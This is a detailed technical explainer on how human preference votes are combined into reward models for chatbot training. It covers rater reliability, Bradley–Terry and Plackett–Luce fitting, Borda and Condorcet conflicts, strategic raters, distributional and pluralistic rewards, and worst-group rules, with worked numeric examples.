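Methods that compare votes need at least three raters whose items overlap, because one agreement rate can't determine two unknown accuracies. MultiPref's raters cast about 184 votes each on average, and the developer can compare each rater's votes with about 550 votes from others on the same pairs. RE-PO can estimate reliability even from single votes, because it compares each vote with the model's prediction, but the model's accuracy then limits the accuracy of the estimates.

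The overlap between raters should also be random, as in random regular assignment, so that a good rater isn't compared only with the same few careless ones. Random assignment also gives every rater with enough votes a similar mix of easy and hard items. Otherwise, a rater who mostly receives close calls will disagree with others more often and get a lower score. Huang and colleagues say that their reliability scores don't unfairly penalise raters who judged many ambiguous pairs, but a confusion matrix has no term for difficulty.

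A project that collects mostly single votes can get this overlap by collecting five votes on a random tenth of the items, as suggested earlier. With 10,000 items and 50 raters who share the work equally, each rater contributes about 100 votes that the developer can compare with four others. For a rater who is right 80% of the time, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is somewhat more than 4 percentage points, because the true answers are also estimates.

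## Fitting one reward score to pooled comparisons

However a developer weights the votes, the reward model still gives each response a single score. When 70% of raters prefer response A to response B, the Bradley–Terry fit puts A's score 0.85 above B's. At 90% the gap is 2.20, and at 99% it is 4.60. If every rater prefers A, there is no best-fitting gap, because widening the gap always makes the observed votes more probable.

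Developers limit such gaps by stopping training early or adding a penalty for large scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues analyse a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores. With λ = 0.01, a unanimous pair gets a gap of about 3.9, while the gap for the 70% pair falls only from 0.85 to 0.83. The largest gaps therefore depend more on the penalty than on the votes.

### What the gap measures

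The gap between two responses' rewards depends on what share of raters prefer one to the other, not on how strongly they prefer it. Suppose two responses are identical except that B contains a typing error. Raters hardly mind the error, but 98% of them pick A, so the gap is 3.9. Now suppose two medical answers differ a great deal, and 70% of raters consider A far better. That gap is only 0.85, so avoiding a typing error raises the reward more than four times as much as giving the better medical answer.

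*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives the assumptions under which the gap would measure quality. Each response has a true utility, and each rater adds a personal bias to it. The difference between a rater's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution, with the same spread for every pair. Under these assumptions, a gap of 0.85 means that A's utility is higher by a little under half a standard deviation of that difference. The typing error breaks the assumption of equal spread because raters hardly differ about it, so a tiny advantage in utility produces a very large gap.

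### Centring and scaling the scores

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, and raters nearly always compare responses to the same prompt. The zero point is therefore arbitrary for each prompt separately. If we added 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and left the other prompts' scores unchanged, the scores would fit the votes equally well. So if a piece of code scores 2 and a poem written for a different prompt scores 1, the code isn't necessarily better.

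Comparing responses to different prompts would give the reward scores for those prompts a common zero point. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt, and their theory favours mixing prompts. But people may not be able to judge sensibly whether a poem is better than a piece of code.

Many training algorithms remove the arbitrary constant by centring the rewards, which leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for example, generates several responses to a prompt and subtracts their average reward from each. The usual version also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt, which discards information about how large the gaps were. Rewards of 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1 become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and so do rewards of 3, 0, 0 and −3. A near-tie then influences training as much as a nearly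 unanimous preference does.

Multiplying all rewards by a factor has the same effect as dividing the penalty on drift by that factor, so a developer who rescales the rewards has to tune the penalty again.

Sun and colleagues argue that any score that ranks finished responses correctly is good enough for picking the best one. They propose ordinary yes-or-no classifiers as an alternative to the Bradley–Terry model.

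### Splitting a ranking into pairs

A rater who ranks nine responses produces 36 pairwise comparisons, but these are not independent. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. Nine responses have 362,880 possible rankings, whereas 36 independent comparisons would have about 69 billion possible outcomes. One mistake can also affect several comparisons. If the rater misreads the best response and puts it last, eight of the 36 comparisons are wrong.

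An analyst who treats the pairs as independent will report standard errors that are too small. Training can suffer too. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all of InstructGPT's comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the comparisons from one ranking together, and they divided the loss by the number of pairs so that a ranking of nine responses would not count six times as much as a ranking of four.

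The Plackett–Luce model avoids splitting the ranking. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on:

P(A, then B, then C) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C)) × e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(C))

With scores of 1, 0 and −1, this gives 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. Three independent Bradley–Terry votes with the same scores would form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A, or the reverse) 13% of the time, which is impossible in a ranking. The two models give the same probability for any single pair, so they differ mainly in how much information one ranking counts for.

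Plackett–Luce still assumes that all raters share one set of scores, and it handles near-copies badly. If raters split evenly between A and B, the model gives each option a one-half chance of coming first. Adding a copy of B with the same score lowers A's chance to a third, although half the raters still like A best.

### Comparisons or average scores

The main alternative to comparisons is regression. Raters score each response separately, and the developer trains the reward model to predict the scores with the least squared error. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the prediction then converges to the average score in the pool, so it does reflect how much people care.

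In the paper's example of a college-admissions chatbot, 80% of users are well off and rate an answer about the Pell Grant 4 out of 7 and an alternative 5. The other 20% need the grant and rate the two answers 7 and 1. The Pell Grant answer averages 4.6 and the alternative 4.2, so regression on the ratings scores the Pell Grant answer higher. Fitting a reward to the pooled comparisons scores the alternative higher, by ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, because 80% of users prefer it.

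Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method using only comparisons will, for some set of preferences, rank responses differently from how average utility would. The two rankings agree if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. Regression averages ratings, so it gives extra influence to raters who use the ends of the scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

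Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same prompts and responses from HelpSteer2, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark, overall and in three of its four categories:

| Reward model | Overall | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0% | 84.2% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
| Bradley–Terry | 91.5% | 80.3% | 90.5% | 97.9% |
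| Bradley–Terry, scaled by strength | 92.7% | 83.5% | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| Regression first, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7% | 85.7% | 94.3% | 96.7% |

Ordinary Bradley–Terry training ignores whether raters called a response "slightly better" or "much better". The scaled version multiplies the loss on a pair by 1, 2 or 3 according to how strong the preference was, which has the same effect as repeating the pair. Scaling closes most of the gap with regression, so using preference strength seems to matter more than the choice between scores and comparisons. The remaining gap of 0.3 points is too small to mean much on a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons.

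Wang and colleagues applied the scaling to one combined label per pair. Applying it to each rater's vote separately could change which response wins. If 70% of raters find A slightly better and 30% find B much better, and each "much better" vote counts three times as much, A gets a total weight of 0.7 and B gets 0.9, so B's fitted reward is 0.25 higher. A developer can't use RewardBench to check whether that is an improvement, because it has one right answer for each pair.

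### The Borda theorem

With more than two responses, pooled comparisons can also produce an order that the majority rejects. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that response A gets a higher fitted score than response B exactly when A has the higher Borda count. They define a response's Borda count as its chance of beating another response, averaged over raters and the other responses.

Ignoring the penalty, the best fit makes each response's predicted win rates against all its rivals add up to the same total as its observed win rates. A response's predicted win rates rise with its score, so a response with a higher observed total needs a higher score, whichever rivals it beat.

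The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score. It also assumes that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, and that the mix of raters is the same for every pair, which random assignment ensures. The other assumptions are less realistic. As Sun and colleagues note, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to rely on similarities between texts. The theorem is therefore best read as describing kinds of response that recur across many prompts, such as short answers, long answers and refusals.

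### An example where the majority's favourite loses

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each response beats the others and the scores that fit these votes best:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.31 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.62 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −0.93 |

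A beats each rival by 60 to 40, yet B gets the highest score because everyone prefers B to C. The fitted model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do. In the earlier formula, e^(β × gap), a larger β means a weaker penalty on drift. At β = 10, training would multiply the odds of B over A by about 21. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the same example with five people choosing a favourite colour.

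If the developer removes C, A leads B by 0.41, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. Adding near-copies of C instead favours B. One copy raises B's average to 80% and a second to 85%, while A's stays at 60%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to clones among the known defects of the Borda count. A developer who collects many poor responses from a weak model therefore rewards whatever most reliably beats poor responses, which may not be what raters prefer among good ones.

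The order also depends on how often raters compare each pair. If they compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either with C, A gets the highest score. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) observes that earlier work on voting and alignment mostly neglected these frequencies or assumed they were equal. Switching to Plackett–Luce doesn't help, because it also puts B first, by 0.49, when fitted to the full rankings.

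B may be a reasonable winner, since every rater places it first or second, whereas 40% place A last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests that this tendency to favour compromises may be one reason chatbots feel like "the safe average". A developer may want such a compromise, but should choose it knowingly.

### Raters who vote strategically

The 60% can make A win by pretending to rank the responses A, C, B. B then beats C only 40% of the time, so B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. Only a little over 20% of the pool, about a third of the majority, has to vote this way for A's average to exceed B's.

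Random assignment limits the strategy in two ways. First, the liars gain only from pairs that compare B with C. A bloc of 5% of raters could supply more than 20% of the votes on those pairs if its members chose their own items, but it supplies about 5% under random assignment. Second, a rater who sees only two responses has to guess which third response is the real rival. However, a bloc that dislikes a recognisable style, such as long answers, can still mark it down wherever it appears, and random assignment gives the bloc its full share of votes on every topic. Contractors rarely have a stake in the result, but users and organised groups may well have one.

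Raters' incentive to misreport also depends on how the developer uses the scores. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a model that chooses each of two responses with its fitted probability and receives queries similar to those in training. They prove that the model affects people's welfare exactly as if it picked a random rater for each query and followed that rater's choice. If raters also choose consistently, nobody can gain by misreporting. When the assignment of raters doesn't depend on the query, each rater's influence equals their share of the rating work.

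The example shows why. Lying leaves A's average at 60% and only moves wins from B to C, the response the liars like least. If the model spreads its choices across the responses, this makes the liars worse off. Lying helps them only if the developer trains the model to give the top-scoring response nearly every time, because lowering B's score then puts A first. Much reinforcement learning is closer to that case, so the theorem is only partly reassuring.

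Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider developers who want the highest average welfare. They prove that one strategic rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. However, any method that gives none of the k raters a reason to lie can achieve only 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case.

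The proposed compromise fits separate reward weights for each rater, takes the median of each weight, and allows for estimation error by assuming the worst case within a margin. Suppose five raters' weights on brevity are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. If the last rater exaggerates to 5, the mean jumps from 0.5 to 1.32, but the median stays at 0.5. A rater can still gain by lying, but the possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per rater, so four times as many votes halve it. The method therefore needs rater identities and many varied votes from each person. Its guarantees also assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the model can adjust each feature independently.

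Other researchers try to encourage honest ratings with payments. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes such schemes and considers workers who compete for long-term influence or money. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that payments are often impractical. They also describe an earlier scheme that gradually shifts weight to the most accurate rater. This scheme has the same problem as other reliability weights when raters honestly want different things.

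### Objections from social choice theory

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. In the example, A is the Condorcet winner, meaning the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. Many theorists think a good rule should always choose the Condorcet winner when one exists. Bradley–Terry fitting doesn't always do this. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that it can contradict majorities even when every pair has the same number of comparisons.

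If a reward model can't score each response freely because its reward is a weighted sum of features, the fitted model can rank one response above another that every rater prefers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states this as a theorem that covers nearly every standard loss function. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy showed that weighting the comparisons differently can prevent this.

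*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) uses Arrow's theorem, which applies to any rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. No such rule can handle every possible set of individual rankings while following unanimous preferences, ordering each pair by the votes on that pair alone, and not giving one person all the power. The Borda count fails the second condition, which is why removing C changed the order of A and B. Majority voting on each pair meets all three conditions but can produce a cycle, which no set of scores can represent.

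Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the best-developed reply in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They note that most pairs have one vote, so the recorded result for those pairs is 100 to 0. They prove that if one response won all its recorded comparisons, it gets the highest score. When several raters judge each pair, the developer can get the same guarantee by training on majority labels. The fitted scores then rank responses by how many rivals they beat, which is the Copeland rule. In the example, A beats two rivals, B one and C none, so A wins.

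The guarantee for single votes applies only to the votes that happened to be recorded. If one random rater judges each of the three pairs in the example, A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, B wins both of its own 40% of the time, and the votes form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. A reward model that pools many such prompts will move back towards the Borda result. Majority labels solve the problem, but they require more votes per pair and lead to the overconfidence described earlier.

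Xiao and colleagues also question whether a chatbot should always give a single winning response. If 60% of people prefer one response and 40% another, it could give each in those proportions. Standard training does this for two responses when β is 1 and the starting model favours neither, but it can fail with three. In the example, converting the fitted scores into probabilities in the same way gives A 38%, B 51% and C 11%, although nobody ranks C first. The maximal lottery that *Jackpot!* proposes also allows random choices, but always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) likewise argues that some voting principles, such as electing whatever most voters rank first, have no clear counterpart in a model of preferences.

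Researchers also disagree about how much average utility RLHF loses. The "distortion" of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses this measure to show how far RLHF can fall short. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives a small example in which the most useful strategy overall loses because it is not the best on any single query. In reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 conference paper, proves that RLHF is nearly optimal on average if the responses in the training comparisons follow the same distribution as the output of the model before RLHF. The loss stays moderate unless the two distributions are extremely different. Developers can match the distributions by drawing the responses for comparison from the model they are about to train.

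How much the objections matter depends on how often such conflicts arise. If three raters each ranked three responses at random, their majorities would form a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, for random rankings, a cycle somewhere among the responses becomes almost certain as their number grows. Real opinions are more orderly than random rankings. *BallotRank* (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 99.6% of 538 American ranked-choice elections, but in only 73.6% of 22,309 polls on a free online service, where ties in small groups may account for some of the difference. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) found that, in 421 American elections, a candidate whom most voters ranked first rarely lost under the Borda count.

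Elections are an imperfect guide to chatbot responses, which can differ in accuracy, tone, length and caution all at once. Most preference data can't show how often majority preferences form a cycle, or how often the fitted score ranks a Condorcet winner below another response, because detecting either requires at least three responses to the same prompt and several raters for each pair. A developer can check on a small scale by having ten or more raters rank four responses to each of a few hundred prompts, then counting how often the fitted order contradicts a majority.

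Conflicts between people are easier to find than cycles. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted separate preferences for 2,387 raters of chatbot responses. They estimated how well each rater would fare under pooled fitting, under a random choice of rater, and under a model that maximises average welfare. Under each of the three, some raters would be worse off than if the model chose between responses by tossing a coin.

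## Handling disagreement that is not error

A developer has to decide what a vote stands for before choosing how to combine votes. Suppose three of five raters judge a chatbot's joke offensive. If the developer asked them to apply its own policy, its staff can look at the joke and settle the matter. If it wanted to learn what the public thinks, the answer is the share who find the joke offensive, 60%, although five votes give only a rough estimate. If it promised to let the raters decide, it has to follow the voting rule it announced, even if its staff dislike the result.

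### What a vote stands for

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge, and the designers can overrule any vote they think is mistaken. Under evidence, a vote gives the designers a reason to change their minds about a fact or about what a community thinks. Under authority, raters act as a small legislature, and their decision gives the designers a reason to act whether or not it persuades them.

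| Role of the raters | Whom to recruit | How to check the votes | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Designers' own labels, agreement | Usually one verdict per item |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Agreement | Usually one verdict per item |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Neither of these | The proportion of votes |
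| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Neither of these | By a rule that is fair, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

The question put to raters should match their role. "Which response best fits company policy?" suits extension, "Would most people find this response offensive?" suits evidence about a community, and "Should the system be able to produce this response?" suits authority.

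Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of a project. Suppose 30% of the public find a type of joke offensive and the designers don't. If the company recruits a representative pool but drops half the raters who disagree with the designers, their share of the pool falls from 30% to about 18% (15/85). The company could still advertise its pool as representative. Coyne warns that such a description can shift responsibility for the chatbot's behaviour away from the designers, who kept control. InstructGPT's developers avoided this by stating that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

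Authority is the hardest role to justify in practice. Raters have standing to speak for the public only if chance or some other fair procedure decides who joins the pool, so assigning items to them at random isn't enough. Coyne adds that the designers probably have to consent to the raters' authority. A contractor's usual workforce meets neither condition.

Coyne recommends giving raters different roles for different qualities. The designers can choose the chatbot's tone themselves, experts can check a drug dose, and a representative sample can report what counts as offensive. The public should decide how the chatbot handles political controversy. In Coyne's example, they would decide whether it should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. A public vote could reasonably settle that question, but it could not settle who won.

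Using a separate procedure for each quality costs more, and the developer still has to weigh the results against each other to get one reward. Coyne acknowledges this problem but points out that a single pooled procedure also contains such weights, though they are hidden.

### Why raters disagree about responses

Zhang and colleagues drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 contested pairs in each of two data sets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and tested it on 50 more from each. The table shows how often the main causes applied. A pair could have more than one cause.

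| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several possible meanings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. The low share for errors supports this, since overlooking an error is the clearest kind of rater mistake. But the researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters, and they examined only contested pairs. Responses may differ in length just as often when raters agree, in which case length would explain less than the table suggests.

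Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give contested pairs smaller score gaps. A regression model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores had an average gap of 1.57 when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them saw a tie. The gap for contested pairs was 1.22, halfway between the two. It was 1.34 for pairs where each response had raters who strongly preferred it.

Some gap is reasonable, because a three-to-one split still has a majority. A better test is whether the size of the gap distinguishes contested pairs from the rest. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random contested pair as more contested than a random other pair. Guessing gives 0.5. Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whether they were trained on combined labels or on all the votes, so a small gap did not indicate disagreement.

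An AI judge showed the same pattern on MultiPref, naming a winner in 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of pairs where people agreed. When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A chatbot designed to refuse whenever some users think it should refuse would therefore lose points on a benchmark that uses such a judge.

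### Several acceptable responses

Comparisons always produce a winner, even if raters would have been happy with either response. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, instead asked 20 people in Malaysia whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable. Three randomly assigned participants judged the responses to each of 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. For 85 prompts, or 79%, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. A reward based only on the most accepted response would ignore the other acceptable ones.

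The 79% is close to what random acceptance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at this rate, each response would have had a 72% chance of being accepted by a majority, and 80% of prompts would have had at least two responses with majority acceptance. The main finding is therefore the high acceptance rate, which shows that these participants rarely thought only one response would do. The pattern of votes adds little evidence that particular responses had their own groups of supporters, although participants' written reasons often described a coherent local or practical point of view.

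A response can also be acceptable without being the best. A developer can reasonably reward the better of two acceptable responses, but training with a weak penalty on drift may stop the model from producing the other one. Chua and colleagues show that developers can find out cheaply where this matters by asking a few raters for separate yes-or-no judgements on a sample of items.

### Votes without a stable preference

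Not every split between raters reflects a difference in values, either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research to argue that developers should check whether votes express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. In 1964, for example, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart.

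They distinguish four types of response. Their examples come from PRISM, a data set in which people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100, and each pair of scores is from one rater judging the same exchange again:

| Type | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference but answers anyway | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
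| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask the question better and interpret the vote cautiously |
| Measurement artefact: the task went wrong | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Correct the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85, which they call real but unsettled | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

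To help tell the types apart, developers can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the responses, or compare a rater's votes on items that involve the same value. Votes that change over time suggest a non-attitude, and votes that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference. None of these checks detects a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative", because that rater is consistent. To find such a rater, developers have to interview raters or analyse how different groups use the scale.

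Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of 44 PRISM cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference. These figures don't show how common each type is, because the researchers selected cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points. The classification also relied on their opinion of whether an exchange gave anyone a reason for a preference.

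The same person can rate a prompt differently when it is reworded. PluriHarms, a data set of harm ratings from 0 to 100, included three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. A rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

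Votes from raters with no real preference damage a reward more when they lean in one direction. Suppose 70% of raters with a real preference favour short answers, but 30% of all votes come from raters with no preference. If these raters choose at random, short answers get 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64% of the votes. The fitted reward gap between short and long answers falls from 0.85 to 0.58, but short answers still win. If these raters all pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough, short answers get only 49% of the votes and lose.

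### Does filtering remove noise or people?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100. According to their appendix, however, the 13 points are the difference between the more consistent half of the raters, who saw more harm, and the less consistent half. If the halves rated equally many prompts, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

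The verdicts come from simulated panels of five raters. Drawing the panels from the more consistent half of the pool, rather than the whole pool, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing them from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some verdicts would change with any half of the pool, so a comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many of the changes are due to consistency.

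The measure of consistency raises a more serious doubt. For each harm theme, such as privacy or self-harm, the researchers divided the variance of a rater's scores within the theme by the variance they would expect in a random selection of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 counts as inconsistent, so a rater who gives every weapons prompt 90 would count as consistent. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harmfulness. A rater who scores five weapons prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 may be separating a question about museum pieces from a request for building instructions. This rater could have a ratio near 1 and still give the same scores a week later.

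Filtering by this ratio therefore probably removes some noise and some careful raters. It also makes the pool stricter, since the raters it drops saw less harm on average. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, which makes it less likely that the filter targets a particular social group. But filtering can still remove a shared opinion from the pool, even if the people who hold it have nothing else in common. Whether the filtering improves a reward model is untested, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge.

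A safer filter discounts only the votes that raters themselves contradict when they judge the same item again. The developer can drop these votes with little effect on the result if they lean the same way as the votes raters repeat, but should otherwise find out why they differ before dropping any. Removing unstable votes also does less harm than removing a rater entirely, because someone who is undecided about greetings may be certain about medical advice.

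### A reward with a mean and a spread

Once the developer has dealt with unstable votes, the remaining disagreement needs a place in the reward. One option is to give each response a distribution of scores across raters in place of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every response:

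P(A beats B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of votes. If both standard deviations are 2, A wins only 64%. A split vote can come from similar means or from a large spread. A second version predicts a probability for each of several fixed score levels.

Developers can use the spread to avoid responses that some people strongly object to, by replacing the mean with a risk-averse score such as the first percentile of the distribution, which for a normal distribution is μ − 2.33σ. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which mixes votes on helpfulness with votes on harmlessness. They measured how often a reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. An ordinary reward model did so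 for 25.1% of the prompts. With risk-averse scores, the rate was 20.3% for the normal version and 13.4% for the version with fixed levels. Accuracy on helpfulness votes fell slightly, from 68.2% to about 66%.

The spread was less useful without the risk-averse score. When they used only the mean, both versions scored the harmful response higher more often than the ordinary model did.

Zhang and colleagues improved the training by using ties and the strength of preferences. Their version detected contested pairs only modestly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. It predicted votes about as accurately as Bradley–Terry (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref), so a developer who only wants to know which response most raters prefer gains nothing from the extra complexity.

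When risk aversion is implemented by subtracting a multiple of σ from the mean, a high score from one rater can lower a response's reward. Suppose four raters give response A scores of 4, 4, 4 and 7, and all give response B a 4. No rater prefers B, but A has a mean of 4.75 and a standard deviation of 1.30, so μ − σ is 3.45 for A and 4 for B. A true low percentile of the four scores doesn't have this problem, which is a reason to prefer the version with fixed levels.

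Comparisons also don't fully determine the means and standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves the predicted vote shares unchanged. If raters compare only responses to the same prompt, each prompt's values could be scaled by a different factor, so the developer can't tell from the votes which prompts have the largest spread.

Fang and colleagues solve this with two anchors, which are fixed quality thresholds. A response gets a label for each threshold, showing whether it passes. Suppose the thresholds are at −1 and 1, and a response passes them with probabilities of 93.3% and 69.1%. In a normal distribution, these probabilities put the thresholds 1.5 and 0.5 standard deviations below the mean. The thresholds are therefore one standard deviation apart, and that distance is 2 points, so the standard deviation is 2 and the mean is 2.

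Anchors raised the RewardBench accuracy of the three-billion-parameter reward model trained on MultiPref from 71.7% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. On the PPE-P benchmark, plain Bradley–Terry scored higher, at 59.3% against 56.3% and 58.2% for two of the anchored versions. The anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from AI judges, so part of the gain may come from copying a stronger system. Each response's labels were also based on a single machine score, so the anchors contain no direct information about how much people disagree. A developer who wants that information would have to ask several people whether each response is good enough.

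### A set of reward functions

If training needs a single score, a distribution must still be reduced to one. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues propose keeping several reward functions, each with a weight, and training a separate language model on each. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the functions that score A higher equals the share of raters who prefer A. For the pool in which 70% of raters always prefer short answers, a function that rewards short answers, weighted 0.7, and one that rewards long answers, weighted 0.3, would match every vote share.

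Halpern and colleagues' method doesn't require rater identities. It trains one reward model on the vote shares, trains the next on the remaining errors, and adjusts the weights each time. They prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally hard, but that a small set can be close to calibrated. In tests on four data sets, two to four reward models often matched the vote shares better than any single function that always names a winner. The gains tapered off at about six models. This comparison counts only which response each function ranks higher. A single Bradley–Terry reward can also predict a 70% share, but a language model strongly optimized for that reward would still give nearly everyone the majority's answer.

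Each function needs its own round of training, and the developer then needs a way to choose which model answers each user. Users can pick one, or the system can show several answers. If the system picks at random by weight, users in the example get their preferred length 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time on average, compared with 70% if everyone gets short answers, but the minority gets its preferred length 30% of the time instead of never.

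The functions also don't correspond to real groups. Many different mixtures of people would produce the same vote shares, so a developer can't assume that the function with a weight of 0.3 describes any actual 30% of raters.

### Groups and the worst-off

If the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, it can fit a reward for every group and check directly whom a response serves badly. Coyne describes "jury learning", a 2022 method by Gordon and colleagues that models each rater and lets the developer choose how many jurors of each kind decide. The outcome depends heavily on how the groups are chosen. Halpern and colleagues object that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that narrow groups may have too little data. With 10,000 single votes, a group that makes up 5% of the pool contributes only about 500.

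A developer with a separate reward for each group can average the rewards or maximise the reward of the worst-off group. Coyne cites a 2024 method by Ramesh and colleagues that prioritises groups with larger losses during training. They defend it as a way to ensure that no group is disproportionately disadvantaged.

Finding the worst-off group requires scores that can be compared between groups. Raters' comparisons of responses don't provide such scores, because the zero point of each group's scores is arbitrary. The developer has to collect ratings on a common scale or measure each group's gain over a baseline, such as the current model's response.

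The method is also sensitive to noise. Suppose ten groups are equally satisfied and the estimate for each has a standard error of 0.3. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 0.46 below the true value on average, and training will favour a group that only appears worse off. Small groups have the largest errors, so they are the most likely to have the lowest estimate by chance.

### When the rules choose different responses

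The result can depend heavily on the rule used to combine ratings, as the following example shows. Three groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of users. For simplicity, everyone in a group gives the same rating on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Response | Group of 60% | Group of 30% | Group of 10% | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
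| A | 7 | 3 | 2 | **5.3** | 2.1 | 3.2 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.7 | 0.9 | **3.8** | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 2.8 | **3** |

The mean selects A, which the largest group loves. The risk-averse score selects B, which 90% of users find fairly good. The worst-group rule selects C, because it is the only response that no group rates below 3.

B wins under the risk-averse rule for any penalty between about 0.5 and 5 standard deviations, so the exact penalty hardly matters here. With a smaller penalty, A wins again. The smallest group is as unhappy with B as with A, but B's score doesn't show this. A risk-averse score penalises disagreement in general, so it doesn't necessarily protect a particular group from bad results.

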